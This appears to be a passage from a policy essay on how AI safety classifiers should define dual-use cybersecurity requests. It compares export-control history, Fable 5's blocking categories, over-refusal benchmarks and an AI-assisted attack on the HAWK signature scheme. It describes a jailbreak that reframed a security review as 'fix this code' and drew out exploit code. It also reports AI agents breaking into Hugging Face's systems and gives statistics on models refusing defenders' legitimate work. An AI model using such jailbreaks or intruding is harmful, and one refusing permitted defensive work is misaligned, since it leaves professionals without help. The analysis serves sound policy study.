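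Security researchers objected in large numbers. Bratus (2015), a researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the proposal's language was overbroad and vague and would damage American defense companies and researchers. He wrote that the bureau's published answers to frequently asked questions resolved neither problem. Even Privacy International, which campaigns against the sale of spyware, raised the same concern in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, finding that the proposal lacked "strong and clear protections" for security research.

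### The carve-outs of 2017 and License Exception ACE

The Commerce Department never put the 2015 proposal into force. American negotiators went back to the other Wassenaar members with a group of technical experts. The group included Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programs for paying people to report flaws. She recalls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the renegotiation took years.

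In December 2017 the members replaced the control on products for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it with one on products for its "command and control". Almost any security product communicates with malware at some point, if only to study it, whereas command and control describes what someone directing an attack does. The members also exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. Both terms cover exchanges with the people or organizations responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix. The researcher in Texas could now send her explanation to Norway without a license, however much it revealed about writing an exploit.

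The second change helped because it separated cases that a technical description could not. Her email and a spyware company's training manual might contain the same paragraph, but they go to different recipients for different reasons. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) also welcomed the clarification because defenders taking down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, often need to share the tools that controlled it with colleagues abroad. The carve-out still excluded some legitimate work, such as a researcher discussing an unpublished exploit with a friend at another university when neither was responsible for a fix.

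The United States adopted the controls in October 2021, in a rule that took effect in March 2022. It came with a new license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), that turned the 2015 approach around. The proposal had required a license for nearly every export, while ACE permits most exports and names the combinations of customer and purpose that still need one:

- It does not cover embargoed countries or those the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism.
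- It excludes most sales to government customers in countries that raise national security or similar concerns.
- It excludes many private customers in a smaller group of countries that includes China and Russia. Exporters may still supply American companies' subsidiaries, banks, insurers and medical institutions there, and may disclose vulnerabilities or help respond to incidents.
- No one may use it who knows, or has reason to know, that the item will serve to attack a system without its owner's permission.

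The restriction on private customers also does not apply to deemed exports, so an American firm can discuss an exploit with a Chinese engineer in its own office. Under the 2015 proposal, the firm could have needed a license for that conversation.

Lin and Trachtman (2018), in *Using International Export Controls to Bolster Cyber Defenses*, identify the need to allow legitimate transfers as one of the main difficulties in defining controlled software. ACE addresses this difficulty through questions to the exporter about the customer. This is workable because an exporter usually knows the customer's name and can go to prison for lying. An anonymous user of an AI assistant can claim any purpose without penalty, so the 2017 solution is hard to copy directly.

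### Anthropic's four categories

In its published definition for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also sorts security work by how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. After the model returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic described four categories that its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
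| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until the company can better restrict access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
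| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it, education | Allow |

Security professionals are routinely paid to run penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into a client's systems. Anthropic accepts that defenders do everything in the high-risk row daily and some things in the prohibited row regularly. It says that only context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission, separates legitimate from harmful work in the high-risk row. Fable 5's classifiers cannot check identity or permission, so they block everyone, and verified professionals have to apply for wider access.

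This is much more precise than the munitions wording, but some of the boundaries split a single task. Reverse engineering malware is benign, while debugging it is prohibited. An analyst whose captured sample crashes before she can see what it does may need to repair it enough to run, and her request for help looks very much like one from the sample's author.

The safety margin mostly affects the low-risk row. A classifier gives each request something like a risk score, and the company picks the score at which blocking starts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set this point so that only requests that looked very clearly safe would get through, and made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. The classifiers therefore block more than the published categories describe. A security engineer could see from the list that her task should be acceptable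 and still have it deliberately blocked.

### Complaints at the launch

Complaints about Fable 5 began within a day of its release on June 9, 2026. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said the model rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that the system had rerouted his routine incident response and forensic work to the older fallback model. The list that Anthropic published a few weeks later classifies those tasks as benign.

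The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* collected stranger cases. One customer reported that the classifier fired in nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Another could not get help editing a résumé for a security architect job. The résumé case suggests that the classifier reacts to the whole subject of security, which a narrower definition with better training examples might fix. The block on "hello!" is a malfunction that no change to the written policy would fix. Because these reports come from users who chose to complain publicly, they show what kinds of error occurred but not how common each was.

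A jailbreak reported by Amazon researchers led to the June export controls, which forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch. According to Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, the researchers gave several models code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked for a security review. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it to "fix this code", then turned the result into scripts that tested the repairs through several manual steps. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

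Moussouris argues that nobody can remove this ability without making a model worse at repairing software, because a programmer who asks for a fix and a test for it is doing standard defensive work. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and said that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already found in its own tests that every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If that is right, the classifier interrupts programmers more often to block something attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but outsiders could check it, since most of the models were on general sale.

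### The 60% claim

Anthropic announced improved safeguards with Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, but press accounts differ on the result. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Interventions include justified blocks as well as mistaken ones, so the number could fall because the classifier got better at recognizing harmless requests or because the company decided to permit more.

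Fable 5.1 lets every user look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Fable 5 had blocked part of that work. The classifiers still block the search for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that companies ship to customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while someone who has only the binary is more often attacking another company's product. A classifier can detect this distinction from the request, which is a great advantage, but it is only a rough guide to who is asking. Attackers can download the source code of any open-source project, and independent researchers who audit commercial software often have only the binary.

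The company also tested the classifiers on sessions from earlier Claude models that an AI grader had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, though more than Claude Opus 5. For a policy's author, the block rate on known defensive work is more informative than the percentage drop in all interventions, because relabeling what is allowed can't by itself improve it. The rate still depends on the grader identifying defensive work correctly.

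### How often models refuse defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), outside researchers Campbell, Kale and colleagues tried to measure how often models refuse to help defenders. They used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Everyone who wrote the prompts was defending, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the time.

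The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when students said they had permission, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team (21.8%, compared with 11.6% when students did not say so). Refusal rates were highest for the most urgent work, at 43.8% for requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% for those about analyzing malware. The models refused no requests about reading logs.

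The study has limits. The three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) all date from 2024. The researchers detected refusals by pattern matching, and they counted vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals. Some comparisons also rest on few prompts. Judging by the published percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained the offensive terms and about 135 stated authorization. The most dramatic figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both, appears to come from roughly ten prompts.

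The finding about authorization has better support than those counts suggest, because Campbell and colleagues also rewrote the prompts in the refused group. When they removed the statements of permission but kept the tasks the same, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, since attackers also claim to be security researchers. They also trained simple programs to predict refusals. Programs that used lists of suspicious words did barely better than chance, while those that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning did well. Deleting a few words from a blocklist would not fix the problem, because the models were reacting to how close a request was to the general subject of attacks.

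*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2026 on 430 pieces of vulnerable software. It asked each model for an explanation of a flaw, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and a working exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept by how much work an attacker would still have to do, from 1 for a file that only crashes a program to 4 for an attack that was ready to use. The researchers counted explanations and proofs of concept with the two lowest scores as safe, and everything else as risky.

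Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Many of the safe requests were refused under a crude rule, because all five models refused every proof of concept, including the 157 that experts considered low-risk. A policy that allowed all explanations and refused everything else would have accepted 73% of the safe requests. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five, accepted 72%. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted only 38%, so it also refused nearly half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. Claude Opus 4.8 refused low-risk demonstrations more often (93%) than high-risk ones (76%).

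Saebo and colleagues attribute 99.5% of the closed models' refusals to the companies' external filters and fallbacks, and hardly any to the model itself declining. A company that wants fewer false refusals from such a model should therefore begin with the classifier's threshold and training examples. The three open-weight models refused at most ten of 1,290 requests each and completed about 60% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

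Even experts disagree about where to draw the line. Two experts looking at the same proof of concept gave it the same score only 52.5% of the time, and they agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. A classifier that learns from their judgments will therefore make mistakes near the boundary, however well the company trains it. The benchmark also treats every exploit request as one to refuse. An authorized penetration tester would count many of those refusals as false positives too, so the burden on professionals is heavier than these figures suggest.

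Safeguards on commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, in responding to a real attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its production systems. The company's engineers tried to analyze the intrusion with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, and the company finished the analysis with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Delangue had reason to emphasize the episode because his business depends on open models, but incident response is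 one of the clearest defensive uses.

### Stated purpose and technical content

Campbell and colleagues conclude that models should analyze the user's intent. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that models should ignore what users say about their purpose and judge the technical substance of the request. They gave three leading models two requests to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download the results, and erase the activity logs. The requests differed only in their introductory text, but the models refused one and carried out the other.

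Newer models also react to introductions, but not in a consistent direction. Saebo and colleagues added a one-sentence explanation to their requests, such as a claim to be working on a lab assignment. This lowered Opus 5.5's acceptance of safe requests from 53% to 37% on a smaller set of tasks, and lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal of risky requests from 55% to 21%. Opus 5.5 may therefore turn away more honest students who explain their requests, while attackers can get past Terra more often with an excuse that anyone could think of. Three other models hardly changed.

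Linder and colleagues have the better argument about users whom a company has not verified. An unverified claim of authorization should not give a user access to restricted information, but it should not count against the user either. An AI company can give a stated purpose the weight it has under ACE only for users it has verified.

Linder and colleagues propose scoring each request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it would improve someone's defenses, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. In one of their examples, a request expands one step at a time. Scanning a private codebase for common flaws contributes little to an attack, writing exploits for those flaws contributes a great deal, and searching the internet for vulnerable targets and running the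 exploits against them completes the attack. A rule that restricted "vulnerability scanning" would treat all three requests the same way.

The munitions entry and the 2013 Wassenaar text lacked the last two of the five properties. Neither text required officials to weigh how often honest people needed the controlled item. The scores still come from expert judgment, and the researchers acknowledge a serious gap: an attacker can split one alarming request into a dozen harmless-looking ones. No definition of a forbidden request can catch that, so detecting it depends on log monitoring.

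### How wide to make the safety margin

Even with a good definition, the company has to choose the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request. The right threshold depends heavily on how rare malicious requests are. Suppose users send a million security requests, of which 100 are malicious, and the company can choose between two thresholds.

| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious share of all blocks |
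|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 5 | about 50,000 | 1 in 527 |
| Looser | 80 | 20 | about 5,000 | 1 in 64 |

The strict setting blocks only 5% of legitimate requests, but legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones 10,000 to 1, so nearly every request it blocks is legitimate. Moving from the looser setting to the strict one catches 15 more malicious requests and blocks 45,000 more legitimate ones, or 3,000 for each additional malicious request caught. The strict setting is therefore worth using only if missing one malicious request does more harm than refusing 3,000 legitimate ones.

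Putting a dollar value on false refusals and missed malicious requests makes the choice between a strict and a looser setting easier to discuss. If a false refusal wastes five minutes of a professional's time at $100 an hour, 3,000 of them cost $25,000. Suppose one missed malicious request in a hundred leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If such an attack does $1 million of damage, each miss costs $10,000 on average, and the looser setting is better. If it does $10 million of damage, each miss costs $100,000 on average, and the company should choose the strict setting. The same company could reasonably use a strict setting for questions about sabotaging a water plant and a looser one for questions about flaws in ordinary websites.

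Three of the inputs deserve particular scrutiny. The number of malicious requests is usually a guess, and the result changes in proportion to it. With 1,000 malicious requests in the million, each extra catch would come with only 300 false refusals. Substitutes also matter. If two-thirds of blocked attackers would get the same help from an open-weight model, the block prevents a third as much harm, and the break-even point rises from 3,000 to 9,000. Finally, not every false refusal wastes five minutes. A user who gets a usable answer from a fallback model loses less, while a hospital in the middle of an attack may lose much more.

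Real classifiers show the same trade-off. *CT0* (2026) reports results for a fast screening model on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones chosen to look harmful, covering many subjects besides security. At one threshold, the model caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. A stricter threshold caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%. In the invented million, that change would add more than 14,000 false refusals for each additional harmful request caught. Ordinary traffic should produce far fewer errors than this test set, but a company would have to measure the error rate on its own users.

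A slower classifier that wrote out its verdict caught 96.6% of the same harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless ones, both slightly better than the strict threshold. The false alarms differed by only four requests out of 210, too few to prove much. Anthropic combines the two methods for Fable 5.1. A low-compute probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags as related to security. This lets the company reserve its most careful checking for requests near the boundary, where a fixed threshold makes most of its mistakes.

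## Exempting published knowledge, teaching and research

Safety classifiers block some requests for information that anyone can read in a library. A policy could prevent this by exempting published knowledge, along with the teaching and research that depend on it. The American government and cryptographers argued over such an exemption for more than twenty years.

### Warnings to researchers in the late 1970s

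In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, about a symposium where several researchers planned to present papers on cryptography. He warned that the talks could expose the speakers and the society to prosecution under the arms export law. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member and gave his home address, but he worked for the NSA. As Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the IEEE held the symposium anyway. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing, and the government took no action.

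A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. His threat was still credible, because the rules did not make clear whether a talk at an American conference was an export. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations called the export rules "a vague but constant threat to public cryptography". In February 1980, the Commerce Department used its own rules to bar foreign scientists from a computing conference in California. It relented when the State Department objected, but set conditions on what technical data the speakers could share.

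George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, was restricted under a different law. In October 1977 the university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. The government withdrew it in June 1978, after protests and wide press coverage.

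The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in the open literature. Middle managers had requested the order, and the agency had no internal procedure for challenging such requests. Inman set up a senior committee to review them, but its members disagreed about another invention, an inexpensive voice scrambler from Seattle. He approved secrecy for it himself, reasoning that in doubtful cases "we should err on the side of national security". The government lifted the scrambler order in October 1978.

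Checking the literature first would have prevented the Davida order. The scrambler order came from a deliberate choice about how to treat doubtful cases, much like a classifier's safety margin. An AI company whose system blocks textbook material should work out whether the cause is inadequate checking or its policy on doubtful cases, because better checking won't fix a problem that requires a change of policy.

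### Voluntary review before publication

In 1980 the NSA also told the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, that publishing the likely results of two grant proposals would seriously harm national security. The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA public-key system, and the NSA offered to discuss funding the work. The House Committee on Government Operations quotes Adleman's objection that he had not applied to the NSA and did not know what would happen if it wanted to classify his results. The foundation funded him, but required him to report any results that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials decided.

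The American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to settle such disputes. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered compulsory prepublication review but rejected it, partly because none of them had sought a security clearance for the work, so they could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

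The group's 1981 report instead recommended a voluntary trial, which Wallerstein describes step by step:

1. The NSA would decide which research areas to cover, after consulting the technical societies.
2. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
3. It would return each manuscript promptly, explaining as far as it could any change, deletion or delay that it wanted.
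4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
5. Neither the author nor the journal had to take part or accept the outcome.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, that a voluntary scheme could be the first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as support for government controls.

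By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found national security implications in two. It settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. This is a good result, but authors who expected trouble could keep their papers out of the scheme. The NSA still worried about a "blockbuster" paper slipping through, and about reviewing a manuscript while a journal was already considering it.

The scheme also had unusually favorable conditions. Wallerstein notes that the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the reviewing agency understood the subject as well as the researchers did. An AI company can't have an expert read every question its users ask, but it could use a similar procedure for the much smaller number of researchers who want to publish a dangerous finding made with its model. They can wait a few weeks and would benefit from an explanation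 and an appeal.

In a May 1978 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the arms rules violated the First Amendment when applied to public cryptography, according to *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive*, a collection kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The study group's public members still had no copy of the opinion in September 1980. Inman testified that lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with it, and the rules stayed in force until researchers challenged them in court in the 1990s.

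### Karn and the disk

In February 1994, Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with encryption source code printed in it. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a diskette containing source code from the book, and the department classified it as a munition.

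Karn sued, and Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). According to the Congressional Research Service, the court refused to review the decision to put the disk on the munitions list. It then applied a test that the Supreme Court uses for rules that restrict speech only incidentally. Such a rule survives if the government has the power to make it, it serves an important interest, and it restricts speech no more than that interest requires.

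Karn argued that the rule failed the last condition because the same algorithms were already available abroad. The court replied that this was a dispute about foreign policy, which judges should not decide. It accepted that the government was controlling the disk because machine-readable code made encryption easier for foreign intelligence targets, not because of the ideas in the code.

While Karn's appeal was pending, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit then sent the case back to the lower court. Commerce also refused Karn a license. By January 2001 the district court had ordered a hearing on the single factual question of whether the disk and the printed code differed materially for someone trying to produce a working encryption system.

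A policy's author should ask how much difference any given format makes. Printing made a real difference for a few months with PGP 5.0, whose code volunteers had to scan and correct, but hardly any with a short program that a typist could copy in an afternoon.

### Bernstein and the source code

Daniel Bernstein's case produced the fullest argument over whether code is speech or a working device. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the arms rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short value that nobody can practically reverse. He thought this distinction was absurd, because an encryption program could easily be built around a hash function. To prove it, he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled less than four printed pages. He left out the hash function, so Snuffle could not encrypt anything until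 someone added one.

Bernstein wanted to publish a mathematical paper about an encryption method, its source code, and instructions in English for programming it. The State Department told him he needed a license for all three. After he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code and the instructions. Federal district judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for him under both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department's later ones.

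In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one against the government in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a machine without conveying information to anyone. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program translates it. She also thought the argument reached too far, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands and that should not give officials power to license speech.

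The majority decided that source code was expression and objected mainly to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard that hardly limited them. They had 90 days to decide, but that deadline no longer applied if they referred a case to the President. An applicant who lost could not go to court. Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. The court did not decide that all software was expressive, and it did not address compiled programs.

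Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, accepted that academics like Bernstein used source code to express ideas. But he thought most people who received encryption code wanted to use it to protect their messages rather than read it, so exporting it was closer to supplying a tool than to speaking. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work. Both sides agreed that code can be speech and a tool, but they disagreed about whether the law should depend on how cryptographers discuss it or how the much larger public uses it.

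On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). New export rules arrived in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and the court returned the case to the original panel. In February the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein in writing that he could post his code, as he had asked to do, but the opinion in his favor no longer had any legal force as precedent.

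### Junger and the classroom

Peter Junger taught a computer law course at Case Western Reserve University that covered encryption. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he worried that the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students, since explaining controlled software to them could be a deemed export. He also wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but that the same chapter in electronic form would need a license if it contained controlled software.

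A district judge ruled against Junger in 1998, calling encryption source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules. It said national security might still outweigh Junger's interest, but the government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rules would reduce them. It sent the case back to the district court to reconsider under the new regulations.

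Unlike the *Bernstein* opinion, the *Junger* opinion was not withdrawn, so it is the firmer authority for treating source code as protected speech. But because it concerned the programs Junger wanted to post, it left unclear how the export rules applied to teachers with foreign students in class.

All three cases depended on the difference between describing a method and supplying a working version of it. In the 1990s, a skilled person had to type, scan or program to get from one to the other. A capable AI model can now turn a precise English description into a program within minutes, much as Fletcher expected of spoken commands. A refusal policy that allows any explanation but no code therefore delays only people who lack a second model to write the code, and it denies working examples to students who learn best from them.

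### The exemption for published information

The Commerce Department's current Export Administration Regulations exclude "published" information, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that posting information on a public website is enough to publish it. The State Department's arms rules have a narrower exclusion for information in the "public domain", which covers only particular channels such as bookstores, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published.

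In the 1990s the Commerce Department excluded encryption software from its exceptions for fundamental research and educational material. It now treats public encryption source code much more like other published work. Authors can post it without waiting for approval. Since 2021 they have also not had to send the notice that the 2000 rules required, unless the code uses non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods.

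This exemption is easy to administer because it depends on whether something is public, which an official can check, rather than on the reader's intentions. It is harder to apply to an assistant. The regulations can exempt a textbook because it cannot answer questions, but an assistant can recite the book, explain the difficult chapter, and help the reader apply it to a particular machine in one conversation.

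### Public attack and the HAWK signature scheme

Cryptographers want openness partly because they cannot prove outright that most ciphers are secure. Instead, they publish each design, invite others to break it, and come to trust it if it survives years of attempts. Restricting knowledge of attacks therefore also deprives designers of the tests they use to choose systems.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs its competitions this way. Digital signatures prove who sent a message, and since 2022 NIST has been looking for new signature schemes that could withstand a quantum computer. In December 2025 a NIST official encouraged people to attack the remaining candidates and look for errors in their security proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). Such attacks had already helped NIST choose between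 earlier candidates and correct mistakes in the winners. One attack broke SIKE, an earlier candidate, in an hour on a laptop.

HAWK was one of the schemes still under consideration in 2026, after two years of expert review. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. HAWK disguises a simple lattice, and an attacker has to recognize the original. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make this easier, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one efficiently.

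Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of Claude Mythos Preview worked together to find a cryptographic weakness, reading the literature and running experiments. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, a second made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The human in charge was trained in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped manage the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

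The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge, the estimated work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions meant for real use remained impractical to break. The designers could have restored the intended security by doubling the key size, but larger keys would have removed HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency.

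Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on July 28. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. No product had to change, because nobody had deployed the scheme. If the weakness had stayed hidden until HAWK became a standard, replacing it could have taken years, and an intelligence service that found the weakness first would have had a strong reason to keep it secret.

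An assistant that refused to help break cryptographic schemes would block this kind of work. If a design is published, nobody uses it yet, and its designers have asked for attacks, the assistant should help anyone who asks. The benefits depend on many people trying, including outsiders with no credentials to verify.

The argument is weaker for systems already in use. In the early 1980s the NSA worried that open research would shorten the working life of American code machines, some of which dated from soon after the Second World War. Publishing an attack on an old system harms its users until they can replace it, even if it helps everyone choose better systems later. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not yet know how researchers should respond if a model finds an attack that immediately threatens real users. With HAWK, the company gave the designers several weeks' notice and shared advance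 copies with government and industry partners, which is close to what the 1981 study group had in mind.

### Textbook answers and new combinations

An assistant should generally answer a question whose answer is in a standard textbook. Refusing delays an attacker by only the few minutes it takes to use a search engine, but it can deprive a student of the explanation that would have made the subject clear. The exception is when the possible harm is so severe that saving an attacker even a few minutes or a few mistakes could matter.

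The harder cases are answers that no single source contains, although every fact in them is public. The HAWK attack is good evidence that such answers can add something. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), cryptographer Matthew Green observes that the attack involved no fundamentally new mathematics and extended well-known tools that anyone in the field could have picked up. The experts who had reviewed HAWK for two years had the same papers, but none had combined them in this way.

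Knowing which published techniques to combine is valuable because there are so many possible combinations. Suppose a field has 200 published techniques and exactly one pair of them breaks a certain system. A researcher who needed a day to test each of the 19,900 pairs would take about 27 years on average to find the right one, while someone who was told which pair to use would need a day. Real experts do much better than blind search, but the example shows how a short answer made entirely of public facts can save years of work.

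HAWK's designers caution against overstating the model's role. Léo Ducas, one of them, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had been working toward an attack himself, thought in hindsight that only one modest step was missing. The university also reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. If that person worked independently, the model was only days ahead, and restricting its answer would hardly have delayed the discovery.

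Adapting public knowledge to a particular target also adds to it. Any textbook on software security explains that a program which fails to check the length of its input may let an outsider overwrite its memory, so an assistant that repeats this tells a student nothing new. But if the assistant examines the software of a particular hospital infusion pump, finds such a flaw and works out the input that would take control of the pump, it has used only textbook principles to produce an attack that no textbook contains. The manufacturer's engineers may need the same answer, so the policy has to treat it as dual-use work.

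"It's all on the internet" is therefore a good defense of an answer only if the whole answer is there in a form the user could find and apply. To measure uplift directly, a reviewer can give people of similar skill the same task, some with the assistant and some with only a search engine and a library, and compare how many succeed and how long they take. A reviewer who only searched for matching sentences would overlook the uplift from combining published facts in a new way, and would mistake a reworded published fact for new information.

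### AI answers as controlled technical data

Just Security argues that the law may already restrict some of these answers. The arms rules control "technical data", roughly the information needed to design, make or operate a weapon on the munitions list. The Commerce Department's rules control "technology" in a similar way. Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information, so a missile guidance design would be controlled whether it came from an engineer or a chatbot.

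The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the arms rules to test whether models from four leading American developers would produce controlled information. In response to straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was right, and they kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the rules. The result shows that models can produce plausible controlled data, but not how useful that data would be to a weapons program.

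Much of what a model writes repeats public information, which the exclusions for published material would normally cover. *Just Security* gives three reasons why they may not always apply. A model can combine scattered facts into something that was never published. Some of its training data may not have come through the channels that the arms rules recognize. And an answer to one user is a private communication, not a publication, even if the model is open to the public.

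The argument about combination is the strongest, and the HAWK attack supports it. The argument about private answers is weaker than it first appears. A teacher who reads a published page aloud to one student has not made it secret again, so an assistant that repeats the page should not lose the exclusion either. Privacy matters only when the answer contains something new, which the combination argument already covers. A new answer's status may also change, because a user who posted it on a public website might turn it into published information under the Commerce Department's broader test.

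*Just Security* itself explains that such a rule would be very difficult to apply. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the answer also depends on the recipient. The same information might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, might be a deemed export if it went to a South African in the United States, and might be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Junger could at least see who was in his classroom, whereas an assistant would have to rely on what users say about themselves. It would also have to decide within seconds whether what it was about to say had already been published.

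The control lists cover much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing, so a company that refused anything near a controlled subject to be safe would turn away huge numbers of students and engineers. *Just Security* recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, accept that no filter is perfect, and consider whether foreign models offer the same help. This advice is sensible, but a company that follows it before the agencies adopt it takes a legal risk, because civil penalties can apply even when a user has tricked the model.

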